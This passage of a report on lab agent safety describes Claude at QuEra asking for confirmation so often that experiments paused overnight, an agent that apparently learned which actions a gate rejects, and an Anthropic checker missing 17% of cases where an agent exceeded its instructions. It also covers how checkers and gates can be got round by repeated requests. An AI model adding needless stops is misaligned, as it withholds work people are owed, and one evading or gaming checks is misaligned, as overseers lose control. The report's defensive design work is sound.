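Finally, a safe command has to exist. Suppose a chemical reaction at 180°C adds 3°C per second by itself. To keep the total at 2°C per second, the heater would have to supply −1°C per second, but a heater cannot cool. The condition in *Safe-SDL* excludes such cases by requiring that at every point in the safe region some available command can satisfy the rule. To meet this condition, a laboratory would have to add cooling or set the limit well below the temperature at which the reaction keeps heating up without the heater.

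*Safe-SDL* treats a physical operation like a database transaction, because laboratory commands come one at a time, whereas the mathematics assumes continuous control. The software creates a request, reads the state and locks the equipment, simulates the operation, tests the result against the limits, carries out the operation, and confirms that the apparatus has reached the expected state. The lock prevents anyone else from changing the apparatus between the check and the action. If a step fails, the software aborts the transaction and rolls it back. Rollback is much more limited in a laboratory than in a database, because software cannot reverse some physical changes, such as the mixing of two liquids.

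### Reviewed commands, rules and approved plans

Other laboratories check different things, at different points between the agent's idea and the movement of a device.

One approach is to restrict the agent to commands that engineers have already reviewed. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Singapore in which each device has a short list of such commands, each with one defined function. The agent cannot rewrite the code behind these commands during a run. It may help improve that code between runs, but the new version becomes available only after a review. Before sending a command, the software checks that the command exists and has all its required inputs, and that each input is of the right type and within range.

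This is easier to review than free-form scripts and suits routine work. It would have suited the trapped-ion experiment less well, because the agent was useful there for writing procedures nobody had prepared. The checks also cover only the command itself. A valid instruction to move an arm into a device would pass even if the device's door was closed, unless an engineer had written a door check into the command.

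A gate called RABIT takes the state of that door into account when it checks a command. It protects a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia from human programmers' mistakes, though the same rules would apply to an agent's commands. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Every action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it starts, and *postconditions*, which should hold afterwards. An arm may enter a device only if the door is open. Once the arm has entered, the software records that it is inside, and another rule prevents the door from closing.

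After each action, RABIT queries the devices for their actual state and compares it with the expected one. If they differ, it assumes a malfunction and stops the experiment. The rules came from three months of recorded commands, existing scripts and the laboratory's chemists. Eleven were general and four were specific to the laboratory, such as a ban on putting an unstoppered container in the centrifuge. The basic checks added about 0.03 seconds to a command, while simulating an arm's path added about two seconds.

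*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on the command and the state for a language-model agent that prepares solutions with a robot arm. Its gate checks that each call is well formed, fits the progress of the experiment, and is physically feasible. For example, it blocks an attempt to pick up the pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. The agent receives the reason for the block and plans again.

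In trials that aimed for a pH of about 5, the gate blocked Claude Sonnet 4.6 once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fifteen times. When the models could consult records of earlier trials, including diagnoses of blocked actions, the counts fell to zero, zero and two. Each count appears to come from a single trial. The fall could mean that the agents planned more safely or that they had learned which actions the gate rejects. The counts don't show which, because they leave out any unsafe actions that the gate allowed. The team also acknowledges that the human-written safety rules may not cover new kinds of failure.

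Google's VERID system keeps a detailed software model of the laboratory and updates it as the work proceeds. Before running a block of commands, the system copies the model and tests the block on the copy. In one case, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips.

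But the model contains only what its builders included. In another of Delley and colleagues' tests, the agent diluted dyes in a series of steps. Each step should have carried half of the dye forward, but about 70% went forward because the pipette tips were touching the bottoms of the wells, where dense dye collected and the plastic partly blocked some tips. The mandatory simulation did not prevent this, and a person worked out the cause from a video. The test used only dye and water, but if a gate tracked a reactive chemical this way, its figures for the amount in each vessel could be badly wrong.

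In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), a researcher at the University of Toronto approved the limits of a whole campaign in advance. The agent had access to an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The researcher approved the goal, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could sample, then enabled the agent in a separate step. After that, the agent could keep measuring without asking for approval each time. In one period of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

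The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Three were identical repeats, three named a well that was already in the queue, and two conflicted with another session on the instrument. One came before the researcher had enabled the agent. The other three concerned a campaign that already existed and a full queue. The refusals are good evidence that the checks work. However, Liu and colleagues state that the checks control access to the instrument and do not judge whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, so the refusals don't show whether the system would stop a dangerous reaction.

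The agent at the Advanced Light Source runs on a framework called Osprey. It plans a whole task in advance, and an operator must approve the plan before anything writes to the control system. The operator can judge whether the plan makes sense, which numerical limits cannot check. But one approval may cover an hour of magnet movements, and the accelerator may change during that hour.

| Design | What it checks at once | Information it uses | If the check fails |
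|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped-ion filter | A whole script | Simulated operations and limits for each device | Blocks, and refers unclear cases to a person |
| PUDA | One command | Name, inputs, types and ranges | Rejects the command and returns an error |
| RABIT | One action | Tracked state of the devices, and an arm's simulated path | Stops the experiment and alerts a person |
| LabEvolver | One action | Form of the call, progress of the experiment, physical feasibility | Blocks, and the agent plans again |
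| VERID | A block of commands | A copy of the current laboratory model | Blocks, and the agent revises the block |
| Toronto | One request | Approved campaign limits and availability of the instrument | Refuses or defers the request |
| Osprey | A whole plan | An operator's judgement | Nothing writes to the accelerator |

### Permitted commands in a dangerous sequence

A gate that checks each command separately can apply its rules correctly and still allow an accident, because the commands may be dangerous in combination. For the chemical vessel that explodes if it overheats without cooling, closing the cooling valve is reasonable when the heater is off, and switching on the heater is reasonable when the water is flowing. The gate would allow one command after the other, leaving the heater on with no cooling.

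When a collaborator played the part of a careless programmer, Wattoo and colleagues found a collision that RABIT did not flag. One robot arm had put down a vial and stopped just above a rack. The script then sent a second arm to a different point near the same rack. Each position was safe on its own, but the two arms collided. The arms came from different manufacturers and used separate coordinate systems, and converting between them gave errors of about 3 centimetres. The limits built into each arm could not prevent the collision because neither arm had any information about the other.

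The team responded with simpler rules. Either one arm moves while the other rests in a known position, or each arm stays on its own side of a boundary defined in software. Both rules reduce speed or usable space somewhat, but the gate no longer has to predict collisions between two moving arms.

A missing command can be as dangerous as a wrong one. At the British Columbia laboratory, the glass door of a dosing device broke because a programmer forgot the command to open it. If a script omits the step that removes a vial from the device, the arm brings another vial in the next cycle and the two collide. Although the laboratory routinely uses every command left in such a script, RABIT can catch the closed door because the next action requires the door to be open.

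Small amounts can also add up. If a gate allows additions of up to 10 millilitres, five additions of 9 millilitres will all pass, and a 40-millilitre vessel will overflow. At Tokaimura, several batches collected in one tank. A gate that compared each batch with the batch limit would have approved them all, but tracking the tank's contents would have let it block the second. The trapped-ion filter does add up effects within a script, and it rejected values that stayed within a limit at first but crossed it after many repetitions of a loop.

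Nobody could list all the bad sequences in advance. The LabEvolver robot has 11 types of action, so a run of 100 steps could take 11¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹⁰⁴, even ignoring amounts and positions. Designers therefore write rules about states of the apparatus. One rule against "heater on, cooling off" covers the vast number of sequences that lead to that state. This works if the gate tracks every quantity that matters and nothing changes the apparatus without the gate recording it. At Toronto, people could also run the instrument directly from the manufacturer's software, and the service on the instrument's own computer had to reject the agent's requests when the instrument was busy. Du and colleagues recommend a lock on each instrument for this reason.

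Blocking a command can make a safe sequence dangerous by interrupting it. RABIT stops an experiment as soon as an action breaks a rule. Wattoo and colleagues point out that this could leave an arm holding a volatile substance where a person might bump into it. A gate that checks the whole script first, like the trapped-ion filter, is less likely to stop an experiment halfway, but it relies on predicting each later state. A gate that checks each step has more recent readings but may stop the experiment at an unsafe point. A laboratory could use both if its reviewers have identified where the apparatus can safely wait.

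A gate that checks commands cannot protect against inaction. If the cooling fails while the agent is waiting for a result, the gate has no command to check, so alarms and automatic shutdowns have to prevent harm.

### Changes that need fresh authority

An agent that adapts its experiment will eventually choose an action that nobody specifically approved. The clearest case comes from Carnegie Mellon University's trial of the Model Hardware Standard. An agent measured a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. The team used a coloured dye in place of a drug.

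In the first run, the highest concentration was 200 micrograms per millilitre. The signal saturated and the curve fit poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (a perfect fit gives 1). The agent discarded the plate, cut the highest concentration to 100, repeated the experiment on a fresh plate and accepted the result. noze and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on a data blog, both report that nobody intervened.

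The researchers had designed the workflow to let the agent adjust the range, so it did not exceed its authority. The essay objects that the published account does not explain who set the limits on this freedom or what they were. It separates three permissions that the run combined: to judge whether a measurement is good enough, to use up a fresh plate, and to change the experiment. A laboratory might reasonably grant the first and withhold the others. At the University of Washington, for instance, the agent that monitors a DNA-copying reaction asks a researcher before stopping it.

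Whether a change is safe depends mainly on whether it stays within the operating envelope. If the hazard review covered every concentration up to 200, halving the maximum needs no new approval, but doubling it to 400 does. The envelope also needs a lower limit, because reducing a quantity can be dangerous. At the Idaho plant in 1978, the solution became dangerous because it was too dilute.

Irreversible steps deserve separate treatment even inside the envelope. Throwing away a plate of dye does little harm, but if the plate held the last of a patient's tissue, the same command would destroy something irreplaceable without exceeding any device limit. Anthropic's standard divides commands into "read" and "write", but the essay notes that taking a reading can use up material or expose a specimen, so a gate should sort commands by their physical effects rather than by these labels.

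Any change to the gate's limits needs new approval from someone other than the agent. About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number was written directly into the campaign record, without going through the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, and no harm resulted. But people are more likely to bypass a gate if they have no proper way to change its limits.

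Carnegie Mellon's second run would go differently under each design. Under the trapped-ion rule, the edited script would need a new token, which the filter would issue automatically if the concentration and the devices were within their limits. Under Toronto's rule, the agent could go ahead if the approved campaign included the new range and a second plate. Under Osprey's, an operator would have to approve the revised plan, and at night the plate might wait until morning. That wait would be excessive for a test with dye, but reasonable if the agent wanted to change the amount of a reactive chemical.

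## Two-person rules and human approval

An action gate that escalates a command leaves the decision to a person, who may be tired, busy or asleep. For their most serious actions, some organisations use a *two-person rule*, which requires two qualified people to take part before the action can happen. The name covers three different practices. Armed forces use a second person to prevent deliberate misuse, experimenters work alongside someone who can object, and analysts have someone else verify a result.

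### Preventing misuse of nuclear weapons

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out a rule meant to keep anyone acting alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon or doing something unauthorised with it. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability programme, know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. If they see one, they must stop it at once. Leaving one person with an opportunity to tamper is a violation even if that person does nothing wrong.

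Several measures make it harder for one person to control both roles. A guard who controls entry to the zone cannot form a two-person team with somebody inside it. Different people store and install the tamper-evident seals. According to *Two-man rule*, a reference article on the practice, American missile silos also have two launch keys, too far apart for one person to turn both.

Expertise can disqualify someone from a two-person team. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) excludes anyone with access to secrets about how a weapon might be set off without authority. That policy is mainly about deliberate acts, but two-person rules also guard against mistakes. An older Department of Energy order, *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, covers both accidental and unauthorised actions and requires each person to have technical knowledge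 of the task.

The US Air Force (2020) has since replaced its 2013 instruction. Staff must still follow the two-person concept and must report any medical or other problem that could affect their reliability.

### Working in company

The American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (ANSI/ANS-1, 2000) is the US standard for experiments that bring nuclear material to criticality or close to it. According to its foreword, an accidental excursion is more likely in these experiments than would be acceptable for a power reactor. Experimenters compensate by operating the apparatus remotely, behind shielding. The standard requires managers to assign responsibility for safety "unambiguously and singularly", and every new programme of experiments needs an independent review.

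*The Pajarito Site Operating Procedures for the Los Alamos Critical Experiments Facility* (Malenfant, 1991) shows how one laboratory put the standard into practice. Each crew had an experienced chief and at least one other member. For any operation on the nuclear material, at least two people, including the chief or a deputy, had to enter the experimental building together. If somebody also had to be in the control room, the crew needed a third member. Any member who doubted that a procedure was safe could halt the work until everyone was convinced.

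Besides having more than one person present, Los Alamos used a key interlock. Each building had one control key in use, which opened the gate and turned the switch for the machine's remote power. The key could not come out of the switch while the remote power was on, so nobody could use it to open the gate during remote operation. The current standard also requires built-in safeguards. *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026), an official reply to a user, confirms that every such apparatus needs at least two automatic safety devices, each able to shut it down alone and independently of the control system.

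### Verifying a result

A person who verifies a result does not have to be present when the work is done. American criticality standards leave considerable freedom over who independently reviews a safety evaluation. The American Nuclear Society says the reviewer may be a qualified person in the same organisation or a competent person from elsewhere on the site. A user asked whether the reviewer needed the same formal qualification as the analyst, and the American Nuclear Society (2014) replied that the standards did not define the reviewer's qualifications. A close colleague of the analyst, trained by the same teacher, could therefore count as independent.

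| | Preventing misuse | Working in company | Verifying a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second person must | See and stop a wrong act | Be present and free to object | Reach the answer without relying on the first person |
| It fails if | One person controls the other, or they conspire | Both accept the same bad idea | The checker starts from the first person's answer |
| Both at the same time? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

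### Sarov, 1953, and the missing colleagues

The accident at Sarov on 9 April 1953 shows why the purpose matters. McLaughlin and colleagues report that most of the experimental team of about ten were at lunch when a lone operator fitted the wrong mechanical stops by hand. The operator then brought the machine's parts together from the control room next door, starting a chain reaction that melted a little of the plutonium. An alarm sounded, and the operator pressed the button that separated the parts.

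A colleague who stayed in the control room instead of going to lunch would probably not have prevented this, because the stops were in the other room. The Los Alamos rule of 1991 would have put a second person beside the stops, but that person could still have chatted while the operator fitted them. The surest human check would have been to have a colleague measure the stops and compare them with the written plan, without asking the operator their size. A sensor that measured the gap could have made the same check.

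Experts at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 and at Sarov in 1997 were also working without others who should have been present. But several other accidents happened even though more than one person was involved. Seven people watched Louis Slotin's demonstration in 1946. At Sarov in 1963, the machine's chief and an engineer broke the rules together, and an engineer may find it hard to halt work that a chief has chosen to do. At Los Alamos in 1952, two people working separately both miscalculated. The record omits uneventful work, so we can't tell from it how much a second person reduces the risk.

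A second person in the room can also be harmed. The onlookers in 1946 all received radiation doses. The reported doses from the 1953 accident were 1 and 1.6 rad, received by the operator and the experiment's supervisor, who entered the room about two hours afterwards to inspect the damage. If a camera or an instrument can show the second person everything they need to see, that person should stay outside the room.

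### How well second checks work

Hospitals offer better evidence, because many require a second nurse to check certain medicines. *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records.

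The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 (1%) received an independent one. In about 93% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the result of a calculation. The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. With so few independent checks, the study provides little evidence about whether independent checking works, but it does show that a rule meant to produce independent checks can produce thousands that aren't.

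When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error in those doses were 29% lower. Nurses may have checked more carefully because they had chosen to check, or more careful nurses may have been more likely to choose it.

A randomised trial was more encouraging. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors. A double check raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, and of a wrong dose for the patient's weight from 9% to 33%. The trial was small, so the second difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, nurses who were double-checking still missed the dose error two times out of three. They could catch the wrong vial by reading its label, but had to recalculate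 the dose to find that it was wrong.

Checking is also slow. Each double check in the observational study took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, checking every command from an agent that issued 1,000 a day would take about 107 hours a day.

#### People who monitor with a computer's help

Unlike a nurse, a person who approves an agent's commands is checking proposals from a machine that is usually right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by having students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer that pointed out events needing a response. Students with the computer noticed only 59% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97% among students without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction,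 the students using it followed the instruction about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person student crews were just as likely as students working alone to miss events the computer did not alert them to and to follow its wrong instructions. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that this tendency, called automation bias, also persisted in crews of professional pilots. Training people about the bias made the students less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events, and it had no effect on the pilots.

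The computers in these experiments were much simpler than today's agents, which can explain their proposals and answer questions. A good explanation could help an approver spot an error, or it could make a wrong proposal more persuasive. Either way, a laboratory should not assume that two people looking at the same recommendation will catch many more errors than one person would.

#### Approval rates for agents

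The best-known approval rate for AI agents comes from programming. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests, and warned of approval fatigue. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly shifted from approving each step to watching and intervening.

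Safety depends on the share of bad requests that people refuse, which an approval rate doesn't measure. If 93% of requests were reasonable, a perfectly careful person would approve 93% of them, and so would someone who refused 7% at random. A 93% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people approve by reflex. Most programming mistakes are also easy to reverse, so users have less reason to study each request than they would beside a dangerous machine.

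The figure is still concerning, because a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has learned that the next one is probably harmless too. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* warns of the same habit in laboratories but gives no data.

### Waiting overnight at QuEra

An approval rule can also fail when nobody is there to give approval. The same essay reports that when Claude ran QuEra's laser experiments, it often stopped for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, so some experiments paused overnight until somebody arrived to answer. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough.

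That preference is easy to defend for a laser on a test bench, which can wait until morning. The chemical vessel in the earlier examples may not be able to wait if the agent stops to ask for approval while the heater is on. Every approval request therefore needs a plan for what happens if nobody replies, and the apparatus has to be in a safe state while the agent waits.

The pauses also depended on Claude's judgement of what was risky. It asked too often, which slowed the work. An agent that misunderstood a hazard could ask too rarely, and nobody would notice the missing requests. A fixed rule in the action gate should decide which commands need human approval, and the agent should still be able to ask about others.

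Nights lost waiting for approval also create pressure to remove the approval step. The essay recommends that a laboratory approve a defined procedure and a budget of materials in advance, and have the agent ask only about meaningful departures, much as the Toronto researcher did. This moves the decision to the daytime, when the right person is awake and has time to think. It works only if the laboratory decides beforehand which departures are meaningful.

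### Whether an AI can be one of the two

An AI is a poor second party for a two-person rule against deliberate misuse, even if human approvers act by habit and are absent at night. Anyone who can rewrite the AI's instructions, replace the model or feed it false data, including an intruder, can obtain its approval and so satisfy the rule alone. A laboratory could divide control of the AI between two people, but the protection would then come from those two people.

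For the other two purposes, the answer depends on whether the AI can do what the second person is there to do.

The second party must know what the command will do to the apparatus. The best models come close to trained chemists on some tests of laboratory judgement, but Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. Checking that a code on a bottle matches an order, or that a figure in a plan matches the original logbook, takes much less understanding, and a model can probably already do this as well as a person. People don't always understand what they approve either. For example, a manager may sign for equipment that only the operator knows how to use.

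It is easier to keep information from a model than from a human checker. The nurses in the observational study nearly always shared information before the second check, and it is hard to stop colleagues from talking. A laboratory can withhold the first party's answer from a model. Anthropic's coding agent has a checker that receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. But the model also needs its own source of facts, because it has only the sensors and records connected to it, whereas a person in the laboratory can look at the machine.

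Two AI models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, so using one to check another is a weaker safeguard than it appears. A person's mistakes probably differ more from a model's, but the person's judgment is no longer independent if they see the model's verdict first and adopt it. The person should decide before seeing the verdict, or should see only the model's objections.

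A checker's refusal must stop the action. The software can enforce this by withholding an authorisation token, but someone could then keep asking until the checker approved. Suppose a checker wrongly approves a dangerous command 5% of the time, and its errors on repeated requests are independent. After ten requests, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A human checker would remember the earlier refusals. A model's refusal should therefore stand until a person has reviewed it, and the software should recognise a reworded version of the same request. The checker must also withstand pressure from an insistent operator, which not every model did in the *SayDo* tests.

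Someone who approves a fatal action can be questioned, disciplined or prosecuted. Military personnel who breached the Air Force's 2013 rule, for example, committed an offence under military law. A model can't be held responsible in these ways. A laboratory can examine its records, retest it and replace it, which may do more to prevent the next accident than punishing someone. But a person must be responsible for installing the model as a checker and for the actions it allows. Otherwise, nobody holds the "singular" responsibility in the American standard.

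#### The two cases

Those who favour an AI second party can point out that only 1% of the double checks required at the children's hospital were independent. A laboratory that insists on a human approver may likewise get a tired technician who approves commands on a phone without properly checking them. A model can independently check every command within seconds, at any hour, and check the last as thoroughly as the first. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that the fair comparison is with the existing process, including its failures, rather than with a flawless person.

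The case against is that an automated checker changes how the people around it behave. The flying experiments allow a rough calculation. Suppose the computer points out a share *a* of all dangerous events, and people respond to every one it points out. They notice 59% of the rest by themselves. Together they catch

*a* + 0.59(1 − *a*)

of the events. Without the computer, people noticed 97%. The combination is better only if *a* is above about 0.93. A computer that pointed out 80% of the events would have reduced the total to about 92%, although it looks like pure gain to add a checker to a person.

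The checker that Anthropic built for its coding agent would fall short of that threshold. Anthropic reported that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Those 52 cases are a small sample and came from programming.

The result depends heavily on how alert the person would have been. Students noticed 97% of events during a short experiment. If a tired person alone at night would notice only 59%, any working checker would improve on that. So the AI's advantage is greatest for long, repetitive monitoring, which people do badly, and smallest for a rare decision that a rested person can focus on fully.

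Laboratories can get much of the benefit without settling the dispute by letting an AI block a command or require a review, but never count as one of the two approvers. An AI in this role can cause delays, but it can reduce safety only if people become less careful because of it. For narrow comparisons such as matching a label, a laboratory could reasonably go further and replace a human checker with a program that did better in tests. Both approvers should still be people for any action that could kill somebody, because even if the AI gets better at assessing physical situations, one person could still control it and it could not be held responsible.

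### What an approval request must show

Human approval is useful only if the request gives the approver enough information to decide. At the Advanced Light Source, an agent matched the name "LL Z" to the wrong device. A request to "move LL Z" would not have revealed the error to an approver, but a picture of the part about to move might have.

Suppose the agent running the chemical vessel wants to raise its temperature beyond the approved plan. The approver would need something like this:

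| What the approver needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The physical action | Heat the vessel from 60°C to 75°C |
| The current state, measured directly | Cooling water was flowing ten seconds ago, according to a meter the agent cannot write to |
| The departure from the plan | The approved maximum was 70°C |
| The worst credible result | The vessel explodes if the cooling also fails, and nobody can reverse it |
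| The remaining protection | A separate cut-out disconnects the heater at 90°C, and staff tested it on Monday |
| The alternatives | Stay at 70°C and extend the run by two hours |
| What happens without an answer | After ten minutes the heater switches off and the cooling continues |

If the agent writes the whole request, the approver sees the agent's answer before checking it, so the check is not independent. The agent can describe its purpose and reasons, but the readings should come directly from the instruments, the limits from the reviewed plan, and the worst possible outcome from the hazard review. An agent that has misunderstood the danger will describe that outcome wrongly.

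An approval should cover only the exact action shown to the approver, as the tokens in the trapped-ion filter do, and it should expire. At Los Alamos, an experimental plan lapsed after two years unless the laboratory renewed it. An approval to heat a vessel should expire within minutes, because the cooling water may stop after the approver agrees.

The approver also needs enough time to review the request and the authority to refuse it. Los Alamos gave that authority to every crew member, however junior. Where two people must approve, each should receive the request separately and answer before learning what the other decided. Otherwise the second person will often rely on the first person's judgement instead of assessing the request.

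### Actions that justify two people

Two careful approvals take too much time for ordinary commands. If each check takes 6.4 minutes, ten checks a day take about an hour of one person's time, which a laboratory can manage, but a hundred take more than ten hours. An action should require approval from two people if a mistake could kill somebody or destroy a facility, nobody could undo the mistake, no physical device reliably prevents it, and the action can wait.

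Few actions are likely to meet that description in most laboratories:

- disabling or bypassing a protection, or changing its limits
- bringing people into a room with apparatus that could start while they are there
- the first run of a dangerous arrangement that nobody has measured
- releasing or combining materials when the result could kill people
- restarting after an emergency shutdown whose cause was a dangerous fault

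Los Alamos graded its approvals in a similar way. The group leader could approve a departure from the plan if it raised no unique or significant safety question. Any other departure needed approval from the chair of a separate reactor safety committee.

A better design can shorten the list of actions that need human approval. The Department of Energy (2026) exempts certain experiments in Nevada from its entire nuclear explosive safety order because their design inherently prevents criticality. Similarly, if a vessel cannot hold enough of a chemical to explode dangerously, nobody needs to approve its temperature to prevent such an explosion.

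Stopping an experiment should never require two people, as long as reviewers have already established how to stop it safely. The Air Force allows departures from its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon, but it does not count exercises as emergencies. A laboratory needs an equally narrow definition of an emergency, because a missed deadline can easily feel like one to the people working towards it.

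## How much evidence a safety control needs

Two people need not approve every action that might cause an accident if a physical device reliably prevents it, but somebody has to decide how reliable the device is. *Safety credit is* the reduction in risk that an analyst can justifiably attribute to a control. Suppose the chemical vessel loses cooling once a year and would overheat, and the evidence shows that its separate cut-out fails on at most one such occasion in 1,000. The analyst can then expect an explosion at most about once in 1,000 years, and gives the cut-out credit for a thousandfold reduction. The cut-out may be more reliable than that, but the analyst can use only the figure that the evidence supports.

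### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, defines four grades of reliability called *safety integrity levels*. A safety function's level depends on the chance that it fails when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, and on its rate of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often.

| Level | Rare demands: failures per demand | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
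|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A level applies to everything the function needs to work. If a cut-out's thermometer fails in 2 of every 1,000 demands, its relay in 1 of 1,000 and the program that connects them in 1 of 10,000, the whole function fails in about 3.1 of 1,000, which is within the range for level 2. Even a perfect program would only lower that figure to 3.0. The standard also has rules for how engineers specify, design and maintain the function, so a good test record is not enough to establish a level.

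An agent with no safety role can still increase the risk by making a safety control act more often. If its commands overheated the vessel every week instead of once a year, the same cut-out would fail to prevent an explosion about once every 19 years. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators give a similar example in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). An AI system recommends less maintenance on a power plant's turbine, so the turbine trips more often, and each trip can force the reactor's protection system to act.

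### What a clean record shows

A control that fails with probability *p* at each demand will pass *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this expression equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures. A control with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

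Showing that a control meets the minimum for level 3, less than one failure in 1,000 demands, takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The minimum for level 1 takes about 30 such trials, level 2 about 300 and level 4 about 30,000. At ten minutes a trial, 3,000 trials take three weeks of continuous testing and 30,000 take about seven months.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new version of the control, and strictly the count starts again. A control also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 demands meets the target of 1 in 1,000, but it would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

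All this assumes that the trials resemble real demands. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the start, and its failures look random only because its inputs vary. Trials with ordinary inputs therefore reveal little about a fault that only an unusual input triggers. For example, the trapped-ion filter's 631 approved scripts put an upper bound of about 0.5% on its false rejection rate but no upper bound on the rate at which it misses hazards.

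Testers of ordinary software concentrate on limits and special cases because they can usually predict what the program will do between them. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, says that trained models can fail far from any boundary a tester would think to try. Retraining a model to correct one error can also change its behaviour on unrelated inputs, so the old test results no longer apply. A laboratory that uses a commercial agent may face this problem whenever the developer updates the model. Adelard also warns against treating a model's stated confidence as the probability that it is right.

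### Where testing runs out

Some systems need far lower failure rates than any in these examples. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement typical of aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. That means an average of about ten billion hours between failures, so a tester running one copy of the system would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

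Repairing faults as testing finds them does not solve the problem, because each remaining fault tends to show up less often than the last. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an earlier experiment in which researchers repaired a program one fault at a time. On that trend, the researchers would have had to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years.

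These figures are for a program that receives ten inputs a second. If it received one a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 16 months instead of a million years. Butler and Finelli consider this optimistic, because slower programs usually take longer to test and someone must also check each answer. Even so, many laboratory protections act rarely, and staff can deliberately trigger them as often as they like.

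Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question from the record of a system already in use. Suppose it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the assessor had no reason beforehand to favour one failure rate over another. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

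A safety control that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running another year without failing, and only about a 1% chance of running another hundred. An assessor who wants to claim much higher reliability needs strong evidence besides the control's operating record.

Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can put a bound on dangerous failures, but not one low enough for systems such as aircraft electronics. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurements, and an organisation that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

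Testing can support a claim that a safety control fails only once in 100 or 1,000 demands, which is enough for many laboratory protections, but it cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

### QuEra's 700 trials

QuEra tested its laser controller on seven kinds of disturbance, including a blocked beam, vibration and electrical noise, with 100 trials of each. The controller recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, a failure rate of 0.7% with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1.5%. If recovering the laser were a safety function, the observed rate would fall within level 2, but the upper bound would support only level 1.

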